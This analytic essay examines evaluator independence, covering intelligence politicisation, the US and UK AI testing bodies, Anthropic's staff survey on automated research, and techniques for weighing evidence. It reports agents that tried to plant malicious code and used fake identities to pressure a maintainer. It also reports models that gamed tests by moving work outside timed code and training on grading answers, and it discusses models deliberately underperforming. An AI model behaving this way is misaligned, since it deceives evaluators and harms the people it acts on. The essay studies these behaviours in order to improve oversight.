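A fixed term protects a director only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. Legislators sometimes set fixed terms so that a director doesn't have to worry about reappointment. The head of the FBI has a ten-year term, but the president can end it early, as Donald Trump did with James Comey in 2017.

After reviewing the intelligence on Iraq, Lord Butler advised that the chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee should have very senior experience of dealing with ministers and be demonstrably beyond influence, and so probably be in their last job. Ministers are more likely to listen to an experienced chair, and a chair who expects no further promotion has less to lose by disagreeing with them. Choosing the chair this way requires no new law, but it doesn't protect the chair's staff, who still have careers ahead of them.

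Another approach is to set up a separate agency outside any ministry with a policy to defend. Australia's Office of National Assessments was one such agency, and its 1977 founding law protected its conclusions from outside direction. Yet on Iraq's weapons it was less cautious than the Defence Intelligence Organisation, which sat inside the defence department. One case can't show that separation is useless. The office advised the prime minister directly, and that closeness may have mattered more than its legal independence.

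In the US, the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 requires intelligence analysis to be objective, timely and based on all available sources. Intelligence Community Directive 203 turned these requirements into working standards in 2007. Curlee points out that the directive binds analysts but not the leaders who suppress their work, and that the director of national intelligence can rewrite it. Leaders can also use it as a pretext for withdrawing reports. The CIA's director withdrew 19 finished reports, on subjects such as white-nationalist terrorism, claiming they had failed to meet standards of objectivity. Curlee says the director offered no evidence for this.

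### The Venezuela assessment of 2025

The National Intelligence Council was working under that law and directive when the White House asked it, in January 2025, whether Venezuela's government had directed the gang Tren de Aragua to invade the United States. On 26 February the council answered that the government had not. On 15 March Trump proclaimed that President Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang, and used the Alien Enemies Act to deport alleged members without due process. The New York Times revealed the council's finding on 20 March, and the Justice Department opened a leak investigation the next day.

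On 24 March, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, emailed the council's acting head, Michael Collins. Kent wanted Collins to "rethink" the assessment by the end of the week and to reflect "basic common sense", according to Savage, Barnes and Haberman, who described the emails in the New York Times that May. On 3 April, Kent wrote that the assessment needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS" (Gabbard or the president). He also asked for more about President Biden's border policy, and said that some people might think this political but that it wasn't.

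Collins agreed to produce a new assessment and accepted some of the edits. Just Security's *When Intelligence Stops Bounding Uncertainty* describes the new language as softer, but the central judgement stayed the same. The council wrote in the 7 April version that Maduro's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating with" the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States.

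The council also showed its reasoning. CSIS's *What’s Normal—and What’s Not—About ODNI’s Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment* lists some of the evidence, including Venezuelan police operations against the gang and the government's view of it as a threat. The National Intelligence Council's declassified *Venezuela* (2025) adds that the gang's small, scattered cells made it highly unlikely to be coordinating migrant smuggling on a large scale. The FBI accepted the main judgement but thought, based on statements by detained migrants, that some Venezuelan officials had helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies. Most other agencies did not find the statements credible, partly because they saw none of the messages or payments that such coordination should produce. The council printed the FBI's dissent and named evidence that might change its own view, such as weapons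 transfers.

Joe Kent reportedly liked the final version and ordered its declassification. Gabbard's office released it on 5 May after a freedom of information request, and it publicly contradicted the president. On 13 May Gabbard removed Collins and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof.

Gabbard's office said that the two had opposed Trump and that she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. The Associated Press noted that her office gave no examples. Colorado Politics' *Gabbard purges ‘Biden holdovers’ on National Intelligence Council* (2025) reports that her officials also cited whistleblower complaints that Collins had been "deliberately undermining" Trump's agenda. Joe Kent's defenders say he only wanted to show more of what the agencies knew about the gang.

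CSIS offers an innocent explanation for Joe Kent's request. More than a month had passed since the first assessment, and the agencies may have had new interviews with detainees. Officials often ask for a second look for such reasons. But the FBI had already dissented from the February version, and its April dissent cited reporting only up to February 2024. Kent's emails also mentioned the political damage. The complaints against Collins may have had substance, but outsiders cannot judge them without the text, and Gabbard removed him eight days after the release.

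The council's assessment reached the White House but did not change its policy, so the assessment gets the second of the four grades. Curlee says, however, that it weakened the administration's case in court. The rules on sourcing and dissent may have helped Collins defend the judgement, but he still lost his job.

Gabbard then moved the council from the CIA's headquarters into her own offices. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that everything the council wrote now needed approval from her or a deputy. An unnamed official told Axios that this had cut the flow of reports "to a trickle". Her office replied that such reviews were normal and would keep the work apolitical. Her staff believed the analysts had been slanting intelligence, which a reviewer can catch. But if the reviewer is the president's appointee, the review offers little protection to a finding the president dislikes.

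Two proposals would at least make such changes visible, and both would suit an AI testing body. Curlee wants Congress to require written notice when a director removes the council's head. Just Security suggests recording an assessment's wording before anyone but career staff edits it, which would have shown exactly what Collins conceded.

### The US testing centre in 2026

The US government's AI testing centre moved closer to the White House during 2026, though parts of this account rely on unnamed sources. Biden's administration founded the centre as the AI Safety Institute, and Trump's re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*, considers the change more than cosmetic. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)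 and tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

In April 2026 a new director, Collin Burns, held the job for only four days, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising he had worked for Anthropic, a company the administration was in dispute with. A ban on directors who have worked for a company they would test is defensible, but only if it covers every developer.

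On 2 June Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave agencies outside the Commerce Department the lead in testing models' hacking abilities. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency were to build a classified testing process, and the NSA's director would decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". They only had to consult the Commerce Department.

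A week later the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its reviews of models while they carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was one of those officials. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

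The centre's later output partly fits that report. It has kept publishing, but the three assessments of named models that NIST lists after June are all of Chinese models. In one, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable model with downloadable weights when it came out. The centre has also issued guidance on handling incidents, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people perform a task. The named models the centre assessed in the year before June were also Chinese, so the instruction may have changed less than the headlines suggested.

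There may be an innocent reason why the US government has reported only on Chinese models. The Chinese developers release their models' weights, so reporting on them exposes few secrets, whereas American developers share unreleased models in confidence. Still, the result is that the government reports only on its rivals' products. The centre's official page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also lists among its duties guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. Staff who must argue for American products abroad have a reason not to publish damaging findings about them.

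The Commerce Department confirmed on 20 July that Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). A department statement named NIST's director, Arvind Raman, as acting head (quoted in Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Fall's departure is not by itself evidence of interference.

The centre took its current name after Trump's order of 29 September replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). A more important change came in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office. An unnamed White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with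 the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said that the commerce secretary had invited Cairncross and Kratsios six months earlier to co-manage the centre. This account is more credible than most leaks because the White House official was explaining the plan, not attacking it.

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The vacancy, the new name and the NSA's role are documented, but the instruction to stop publishing and the new reporting line rest on the accounts of unnamed officials.

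Some people told the Associated Press that being close to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. This is Gates's argument, and it has some force because the centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. But none of these accounts mentions any protection for the centre's independence, such as a secure term for the director or a right to publish.

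### The case for secrecy

The reported instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. An attacker can learn from a detailed report which model to use and for what, and developers can train their models to pass a published test. These are good reasons to keep some methods and results classified.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted much of this in a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He praised the NSA's expertise and warned that adversaries might steal or sabotage American technology. But he asked them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible", because open findings help other researchers and had alerted businesses to security flaws in Chinese models.

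An evaluator can work in secret and still be independent. The National Intelligence Council's assessments are usually classified, but analysts from a dozen or so agencies comment on the drafts and can record a dissent. Trump's June order does not require the same for the NSA director's decisions. The government could also publish a few lines about each classified assessment, giving the version tested, the date, whether the model crossed the threshold and whether any agency disagreed. That would give attackers little they could use and make it much harder for officials to release only the results they liked.

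### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and the more advanced Mythos 5 by using export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic said it could comply only by cutting off every user. Both models returned on 1 July, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

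Wall Street Journal reporter Amrith Ramkumar told PBS that officials feared users could write prompts that got around Fable 5's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Few specifics were public.

No published US government assessment appears to have supported the withdrawal. NIST lists none for either model, and the classified testing process that Trump had ordered ten days earlier was not due until 1 August. In April, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had published an evaluation that found continued improvement in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills. But that was an earlier model, and a test of what a model can do does not show whether users can defeat its safeguards. Officials may have had a sound assessment they kept secret.

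In this case, officials may have wanted to find that a model was dangerous. The administration had already designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". It let the models return after 19 days, which could mean that Anthropic had fixed a serious flaw or that the flaw had never been serious. But Anthropic had itself kept Mythos Preview from general release because of its hacking ability, so the officials' fear was plausible. The Commerce Department could have let an outside tester try the prompts, then published how serious the problem was once Anthropic had repaired the safeguards.

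### Britain's AI Security Institute

Formally, the British institute is hardly more independent than the American centre. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*), and its interim director has appeared beside the AI minister in a DSIT press release. According to the UK AISI, the government also has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that include commitments to work with the institute. A harsh finding could therefore embarrass companies that ministers have partnered with.

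Even so, the institute publishes more about American models. Besides the April evaluation, it disclosed in August that agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models had misbehaved during one of its tests. The agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer into approving the code. The institute disclosed this about a week after the test, although the incident reflected badly on its controls. It has been slower to publish broader findings. The UK AISI's first public analysis of trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, came after two years of testing.

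The larger budget probably helps. It may also help that British ministers have less at stake, since American companies build most of the models concerned. The institute has not yet faced a public test of its independence like the Venezuela assessment. If a finding threatened a policy ministers cared about, they could probably give the same instruction American officials reportedly gave in June.

Joint testing gives the UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, some protection without a new law. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published in July, found that this Chinese model trailed the leading American ones. Officials in Washington would have welcomed that result, but it is easier to believe because the British testers do not work for the White House. Joint testing would be more useful for American models, where officials in Washington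 have more reason to prefer a particular answer. When CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute, the two bodies jointly tested two American models before release and published what they found.

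## Collecting evidence evenly: the staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6

An independent assessor can still reach the wrong answer if the people who gathered the evidence checked some of it more carefully than the rest. Anthropic's survey of its own staff in early 2026 is an unusually well-documented example, because the company published the initial answers and METR later examined how Anthropic had followed up on them.

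### Why Anthropic asked its staff

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic", which was one of the company's capability thresholds at the time. Anthropic worried that models able to do AI research could speed up AI development so much that its methods for assessing and reducing risk would no longer work.

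Anthropic had built tests to rule out that a model could do a researcher's job, but Opus 4.6 did too well on most of them. On one set of research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have been strong evidence that the model couldn't do the job, and it scored 0.61. In another test, with the help of experimental scaffolding, it made a piece of code run 427 times faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to achieve a 300-fold speedup. High scores on short, well-defined tasks don't prove that a model can do a researcher's job, which involves weeks of ambiguous work, but such tasks can no longer be used to rule it out. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic explained that it therefore based its rule-out mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, and called the case for it "more tenuous than for any previous model".

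### Sixteen answers, five of them unwelcome

The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its scaffolding and tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then sent direct messages to those last five people, but not to the other eleven. Its motive was reasonable, since several of the five had given other answers that seemed to contradict their view, such as that the model probably couldn't manage week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company counted the result as zero out of 16.

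The system card gave both the first answers and the final count. But Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, stated only that "none of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". Readers had to look up the system card to learn that five people had first answered otherwise. Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low, based on the final count and a few weaker pieces of evidence.

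The survey's result had limited consequences for Anthropic. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to maintain security measures it already had and make a written case that it had controlled the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. It had already decided to publish a report of that kind. It also had no fixed rule for interpreting the survey, and expected a model that crossed the threshold to get "many affirmative responses" from most or all parts of the company. Five out of 16 might well have fallen short of that, so Anthropic could probably have reported the five and still ruled the danger out.

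### METR's review

METR studied the risk report's section on automated research from March 2026 and published its findings in May, under terms that still let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic showed METR the survey questions and summaries of the five follow-ups. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists these problems with the survey and how the company reported it:

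| Problem | METR's rating | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as under 50% | Significant | Someone who thinks the chance is 40% gives the same answer as someone who thinks it is zero |
| Staff may misjudge what AI does for their work | Significant | Even honest, careful answers can be wrong |
| The risk report counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | The published total was inaccurate |
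| The title and wording hinted at the expected answer | Minor | People may play down what the model can do |
| Anthropic questioned only the five again | Minor | People may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor | Even if nobody in a random sample of 16 says yes, up to about 17% of all staff might |
| The risk report left out that the improvements to scaffolding would be "modest" | Minor | Readers would think staff had ruled out more than they had |

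The missing answer came from one of the five. Anthropic told METR that this person had never directly said the model fell short of the threshold, but "was clearly answering something different". This was the company's interpretation of the person's view, though it may be correct. METR proposed saying instead that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%.

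The survey's wording was mildly leading. Its title named ASL-4, the safety level in question, and its opening line told staff that their answers would be a main input to ruling that level in or out. METR thought it fair to mention the purpose but suspected that the emphasis might make people slightly more likely to rule out ASL-4. The key question also sat in a table whose label referred to abilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months, so respondents who did expect to see them had to contradict the label.

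METR had no reason to think that the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it noted that it had seen only summaries. It called the follow-up a minor issue, even though it changed the count from five to zero, because it reserved "significant" for problems that create meaningful doubt about a claim, and the crude scale had already weakened the evidence more. If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher, the count would still have been zero. Concluding that the risk was "very low" therefore required other evidence.

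METR also found gaps in the argument around the survey. Anthropic had treated AI research as an early warning for dangerous automation in other sciences. METR thought this was likely right but wanted the company to argue for it. A model also doesn't have to replace researchers completely to be dangerous. If it did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

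METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in the risk report. Anthropic could not have known in February how those months of use would turn out, so they can't justify its confidence at the time. Anthropic did have some better evidence that it didn't publish, including examples of the model's mistakes. METR found this evidence meaningful but not sufficient.

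Before publishing, METR wrote two reviews, one of the report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would disclose the missing answer and restore the word "modest". METR expected the public report to include these corrections, and promised another review if the actual changes affected its opinion.

### What happens when only some people get a second question

Suppose 30% of people change their answer when asked the same question again, whichever answer they gave first. If Anthropic follows up only the five unwelcome answers, an average of 3.5 of them remain (5 × 0.7). If it follows up all sixteen answers, an average of 3.3 of the other eleven respondents switch to the unwelcome answer (11 × 0.3). That brings the average total to 6.8, almost twice as many, although the respondents are equally unreliable in both cases.

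The 6.8 isn't the true number either, since random changes of mind push any count towards half of the respondents. But by asking everyone again, a company would find out that the answers to its question were unstable. If it asked only the five again, it would see some warnings disappear and might think it had cleared up a misunderstanding.

This illustrates a mechanism but doesn't show what happened at Anthropic. If each of five people had a 30% chance of changing their answer, four or more would do so only about 3% of the time. Four of the five at Anthropic did, so random changes of mind are a poor explanation. The contradictions in people's other answers make a real misunderstanding more likely, though outsiders couldn't distinguish that from subtle pressure in the conversations.

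If four or five of the 16 people misread the question in one direction, however, some of the others may have misread it in the other. They could have pictured a colleague more senior than an entry-level researcher, or judged the model by the tools they happened to use. Anthropic had included people who weren't the model's heaviest users to avoid skewing the results, but METR was especially doubtful that people could judge the upper limits of a model they hadn't used much. Some of the reassuring answers may therefore have deserved a follow-up question as much as the alarming ones did.

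### Repairing the survey

Most of the problems are easy to fix. METR recommended neutral wording and either an option for "very unlikely", such as under 1%, or a box where people can enter any percentage. It also recommended surveying more people and describing how long each had used the model. If respondents had given percentages, Anthropic could have reported how many put the chance above 1%, 10% and 50%, and readers could have decided which figure mattered.

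Testers should write their clarifying questions before the survey goes out, then ask everyone those questions. With 16 people, this might take a day or two. In a larger survey, they could question random samples of those who gave alarming answers and those who gave reassuring ones, then scale up the results. They could also look for contradictions, provided they check both kinds of answers. If an employee says the model has multiplied their output several times over but calls replacement unlikely, testers should ask why, since there may be a good explanation.

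The interviewer should have no stake in the release, should not know each person's first answer, and should keep respondents' names from managers. An embedded evaluator could do this.

The company should then publish the first answers, the final answers and the number of people who never clearly answered. Anthropic moved partly in this direction with its next survey, on Claude Mythos Preview in April. METR had sent the company a list of its disagreements in late March, but the system card doesn't show whether that prompted the change. Of 18 participants, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic reported these answers without following up with the participants, but added that it suspected the numbers would fall after "a clarifying dialogue". It may be right, but it based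 this suspicion on a dialogue it had held only with people who gave unwelcome answers.

Anthropic also wrote that the April results were consistent with the model not being a replacement for such a researcher. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Mythos The System Card* that results must be inconsistent with a danger to rule it out. A survey in which a few people say yes can be consistent with both the danger and its absence. He was right about the survey, but Anthropic ruled out the danger mainly because of its experience of using the model every day. That judgement came from the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find it hard to check.

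Even a perfect survey would measure only what staff believe, and those beliefs can be wrong. In an earlier METR experiment, developers expected AI to speed them up, but it slowed them down. Colleagues may also share the same mistaken belief. METR suggested adding measures that don't depend on opinion, such as how efficiently the company's algorithms use computing power or how much it spends on various research inputs.

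Evidence of this kind became more important as the tests became less informative. By August 2026 Anthropic's threshold for automated research was a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and SiliconANGLE reported that the company believed its models had not reached it. But *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's risk report but had not done so.

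### Discarded runs and rechecked scores

Automated test results don't change under questioning, as people's answers can, but testers still choose which results to check. Suppose a model crosses an alarm level in half of all runs. If testers repeat the test only after an alarming score, and accept the second result, they will report an alarm 25% of the time. If they repeat it only after a reassuring score, they will report one 75% of the time. In either case, they could defend each rerun as a sensible precaution.

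Anthropic ran its automated research tests in a way that made a finding of danger more likely. For Opus 4.6, its testers ran each test 30 times, improved the prompts by studying failures, and in most cases reported the highest score. This suits a test designed to rule out a danger, because failing a test does little to show that a model lacks an ability. But Anthropic based its rule-out on the survey instead, where the extra checking made a finding of danger less likely.

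High scores need checking because models can cheat. Mythos Preview cheated in two new ways during its tests. It moved work outside the part of a program that the testers were timing, and it trained a forecasting model on the answers used for grading. Anthropic excluded invalid runs, and people checked every top-scoring run by hand. The company also ran automated checks on every transcript for problems such as broken tools and refusals, which can make a capable model fail. Without these checks, examining only the top scores could have biased the results towards reassurance. Anthropic also found a bug that had given some models less working memory than they could use, and it reran the tests on Opus 4.6 to see whether its scores had suffered.

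How testers handle a suspicious run can also affect the score. When Anthropic improved its cheating detector for BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark that doesn't test dangerous capabilities, it found 11 questions that a team of agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions, and the agents still got eight right. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by almost four times as much. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three such answers wrong without rerunning them, and rechecked only the best-scoring setup.

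Unequal conditions can bias a comparison even if nobody discards any evidence. In a trial of virus protocols, experts using Opus 4.6 made more critical errors on average than an earlier group using Opus 4.5 (6.6 against 5.6). They also had three days for the task instead of four, which Anthropic acknowledged might explain some of the difference. Both groups made far more errors than Anthropic's alarm level of 1.8, but if the averages had been closer to that level, the missing day could have decided the result.

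An assessor who hopes to find danger can use the same methods to get that result, so a success after ten more attempts needs at least as much checking as one on the first try.

Testers can guard against bias in both directions by deciding whether a run is valid before they see its score. They can write the criteria in advance and have a colleague apply them to the transcript with the score hidden. If the transcript makes the result obvious, they can apply the same checks to every run, or to a random sample of high and low scores. They should also log every run they start and, for each one they discard, record the reason and who discarded it. If they then publish the results with and without the discarded runs, readers can see whether the exclusions changed the answer.

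## Weighing the evidence: what analytic techniques do and do not correct

Testers who have checked every run with equal care still have to decide what the results mean. A model that fails most of its hacking tasks may lack the skill, may have had poor tools, or may have failed on purpose. Analysts of Iraq's weapons faced a similar choice when UN inspectors found nothing at suspect sites, and many chose the explanation that fitted what they already believed. After that failure, US intelligence agencies put more effort into teaching analysts set procedures for weighing evidence.

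An analytic technique could make judgements more accurate or less open to influence from a preferred conclusion, and it might do one without the other. A technique that adds nothing when an analyst is under no pressure might still stop a manager from dismissing an unwelcome finding. Another might improve estimates but fail as soon as the director wants a particular answer. Researchers have mostly tested whether these techniques reduce bias, and sometimes whether they improve accuracy, but have paid little attention to pressure from superiors.

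### What the US required after Iraq

The 2004 law that requires objective analysis also required the agencies to challenge their own conclusions through "alternative analysis". Three years later, the first version of Directive 203 required analysts to routinely use structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures meant to reduce bias in reasoning about evidence. Agencies trained their staff in these techniques, and allied services such as Britain's did much the same.

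The current version of the directive, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, no longer names structured techniques, but it sets nine standards for written analysis, several of which would have helped in 2002. Analysts should separate evidence from assumptions and judgements, state any assumption an argument depends on, and explain what follows if that assumption is wrong. They should also assess plausible alternatives and explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones. Under that last rule, the agencies would have had to explain their new certainty about Iraq's biological weapons.

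The directive is less practical about pressure. It states that judgements "must not be influenced by the force of preference for a particular policy", but an analyst who doesn't notice the influence can't obey. Another clause, more useful to AI evaluators, tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to lower the risk of being wrong, which rules out being vague to escape blame.

Analysts used the techniques less than one would expect from the training. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Artner, Girven and Bruce, examined 63 intelligence reports from 2013 and 2014. Only 16 clearly used a technique, and two more mentioned one in a box or appendix. Nearly everyone interviewed for the study said many analysts found the techniques too slow.

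The reports that used techniques considered a wider range of outcomes, while the others tended to assume that current trends would continue. This is only modest evidence for the techniques, because the reviewers judged the writing and reasoning and did not check which reports turned out to be right. More careful analysts may also be more likely to choose a technique.

### Checking the assumptions behind a rule-out

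In a key assumptions check, one of the simplest techniques, analysts write down their judgement and list what must be true for it to hold. For each assumption, they look for evidence for and against it, note what they don't know, and ask whether it was once true but no longer is. Then they work out what would happen to the judgement if it were false. Artner and colleagues describe a CIA paper that did this for four assumptions behind a widely shared view. An appendix gave the analysts' confidence in each assumption, including dissenting opinions, and how much the conclusion depended on it.

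An AI team could do the same before concluding that a model can't take over a company network:

| Assumption | What would cast doubt on it | Consequence if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| The testers drew out the model's best performance | A second team gets a much higher score with other tools | The score shows only the least the model can do |
| The model was trying | Its score jumps after brief training on a few solved examples | The same, and the model's other low scores become suspect |
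| The practice networks are as hard to attack as real ones | Real companies leave old flaws unrepaired for months | The test understates the danger |
| Attackers won't soon have better tools than the testers had | Someone publishes stronger software for running teams of agents | The rule-out was sound but has expired |

The third assumption can also fail in the other direction. If nobody defends the practice networks, a high score may overstate the danger, so a team that finds an alarming result needs its own list of assumptions.

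It is largely unknown whether such a check makes judgements more accurate. Artner and colleagues found little or no evidence on whether individual techniques correct the errors they target. If analysts had done such a check in 2002, the assumption that Iraq still had weapons would probably have topped the list. But they had an explanation for every site where no weapons were found, so they could have marked the assumption "well supported".

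A team under pressure may find it easier to list only assumptions that nobody doubts. Asking someone outside the team to write the list would make this harder. So would publishing the list with the result, because readers would notice if it left out the assumption that the model was trying.

### Heuer's matrix

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed the analysis of competing hypotheses to stop people from settling on the first explanation that fits. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well can't help anyone choose between them, however impressive it looks. The method has eight steps:

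1. List all the possible explanations.
2. List the relevant evidence.
3. Draw a matrix and rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't distinguish between the explanations.
5. Add up the evidence against each explanation. The one with the least against it leads.
6. Check whether the answer would change if a few important items were wrong.
7. Report the conclusion, including how likely the alternatives are.
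8. Name future observations that would change it.

Ratings usually run from −2 (highly inconsistent) to +2 (highly consistent), and only the negative ones count towards the total. In the invented matrix below, testers try to explain a low score on a set of hacking tasks.

| Finding | The model lacks the ability | Elicitation was weak | The model held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| It scored low | +2 | +2 | +2 |
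| Better tools and more attempts barely helped | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| It failed tasks that a weaker predecessor solved | −1 | +1 | +2 |
| Its transcripts show no sign that it noticed the test | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Total evidence against | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The low score in the first row drops out at step 4 because it fits all three explanations, although a hurried team would quote it as its main evidence. A team without a matrix might not have noticed this or considered that the model could have held back.

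The totals are less helpful. Inability and holding back tie at −1, and a single rating can break the tie. A tester who rates the third finding −2 against inability will conclude that the model held back, while one who rates the clean transcripts −2 against holding back will conclude that it lacks the ability. Heuer's method has no fixed rule for when an inconsistency deserves −2, so a tester can reach whichever answer they want with one defensible change.

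The method also ignores supporting evidence and how common each explanation is to begin with. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability, uses both. Suppose experience suggests that 70% of such low scores come from inability, 25% from weak elicitation and 5% from models holding back. Suppose too that the other three findings would appear together 17%, 8% and 24% of the time under those respective explanations. Multiplying each pair gives 0.119, 0.020 and 0.012. Dividing each product by their total, 0.151, puts inability at about 79%, weak elicitation at 13% and holding back at 8%, whereas the matrix scored inability and holding back equally.

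Pressure can distort this calculation too. If someone raises the starting figure for holding back to 20% and lowers inability to 55%, the final figure for holding back becomes 30%. But a critic can ask where the 20% came from, which is much easier than arguing about whether a clean transcript is "inconsistent" or "highly inconsistent".

### Fifty analysts and four imaginary tribes

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer called the method a "surprisingly effective, proven process". The most detailed experiment, reported by Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, doesn't support this. They randomly divided 50 British intelligence analysts into two groups of 25. One group learned the method in a half-day session and then used it, while the other used whatever approach it liked.

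Both groups had to work out which of four imaginary tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common each of 12 traits was in each tribe. If one treats the traits as independent, Bayes' theorem gives a 46% chance that he belonged to the Conda tribe, the most likely of the four.

Nine of the 25 trained analysts (36%) chose the Conda, compared with eight of the 24 untrained analysts who gave an answer (33%). Guessing would have produced about 25%. Only three trained analysts used the tribes' population shares, compared with 13 of the 25 untrained ones, probably because the method doesn't call for them. Twenty of the 25 trained analysts ranked at least two tribes equally, producing ties like the one in the matrix above.

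The method did change how analysts worked. Those trained in it were more likely than untrained analysts to consider all the evidence (23 against 17) and to ask whether their conclusion would survive a change in the assumptions (15 against one). But most did not follow it fully. Heuer's rule is to count only the evidence against each tribe. Five trained analysts did this, while 19 also counted the evidence in favour. Ignoring the rule was arguably more sensible, since supporting evidence matters too.

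The researchers also asked the analysts for the probability of each of the four tribes. These probabilities should add up to 100%, but their total averaged 154% in the untrained group and 177% in the trained one. On average, the trained analysts' probabilities were 26 percentage points from the right answers and the untrained analysts' were 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A separate paper reports these figures, but they come from the same 50 people, so they can't count as a second confirmation.

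The sample is also too small to rule out a real benefit, since the three-point difference in correct answers is compatible with anything from a large harm to an improvement of more than 25 points. The analysts were inexperienced too, with an average of 14 months in the job.

Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with such a tidy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. This is reasonable for the scoring rule, but less so for the first step, listing the hypotheses. The exercise named all four tribes, so it couldn't show whether a matrix helps people think of hypotheses they would otherwise miss. An AI team may need that help, because it may forget that a model can hold back.

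Other tests have mostly been discouraging. Artner and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which structured hypothesis testing markedly improved accuracy on only one of two tasks. In another, from 2004, Heuer's method reduced confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes) only among people with no background in intelligence work.

Martha Whitesmith tested the version of the analysis of competing hypotheses that Britain's Cabinet Office taught to analysts. It did not significantly reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The possibility of deception had the most effect on how much people trusted a piece of information, and it would also matter to anyone who suspects a model of deliberately underperforming. In *Predicting Serial Position Effects*, a chapter that pools earlier experiments on the order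 of evidence, Whitesmith found no compelling reason to think that these biases work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere. If they work the same way, experiments with people other than analysts are also relevant. *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, by Maegherman, Ask and colleagues, reports one with 191 law students. Together, six experiments with analysts, students and others show little or no overall benefit from the method, and possibly some harm.

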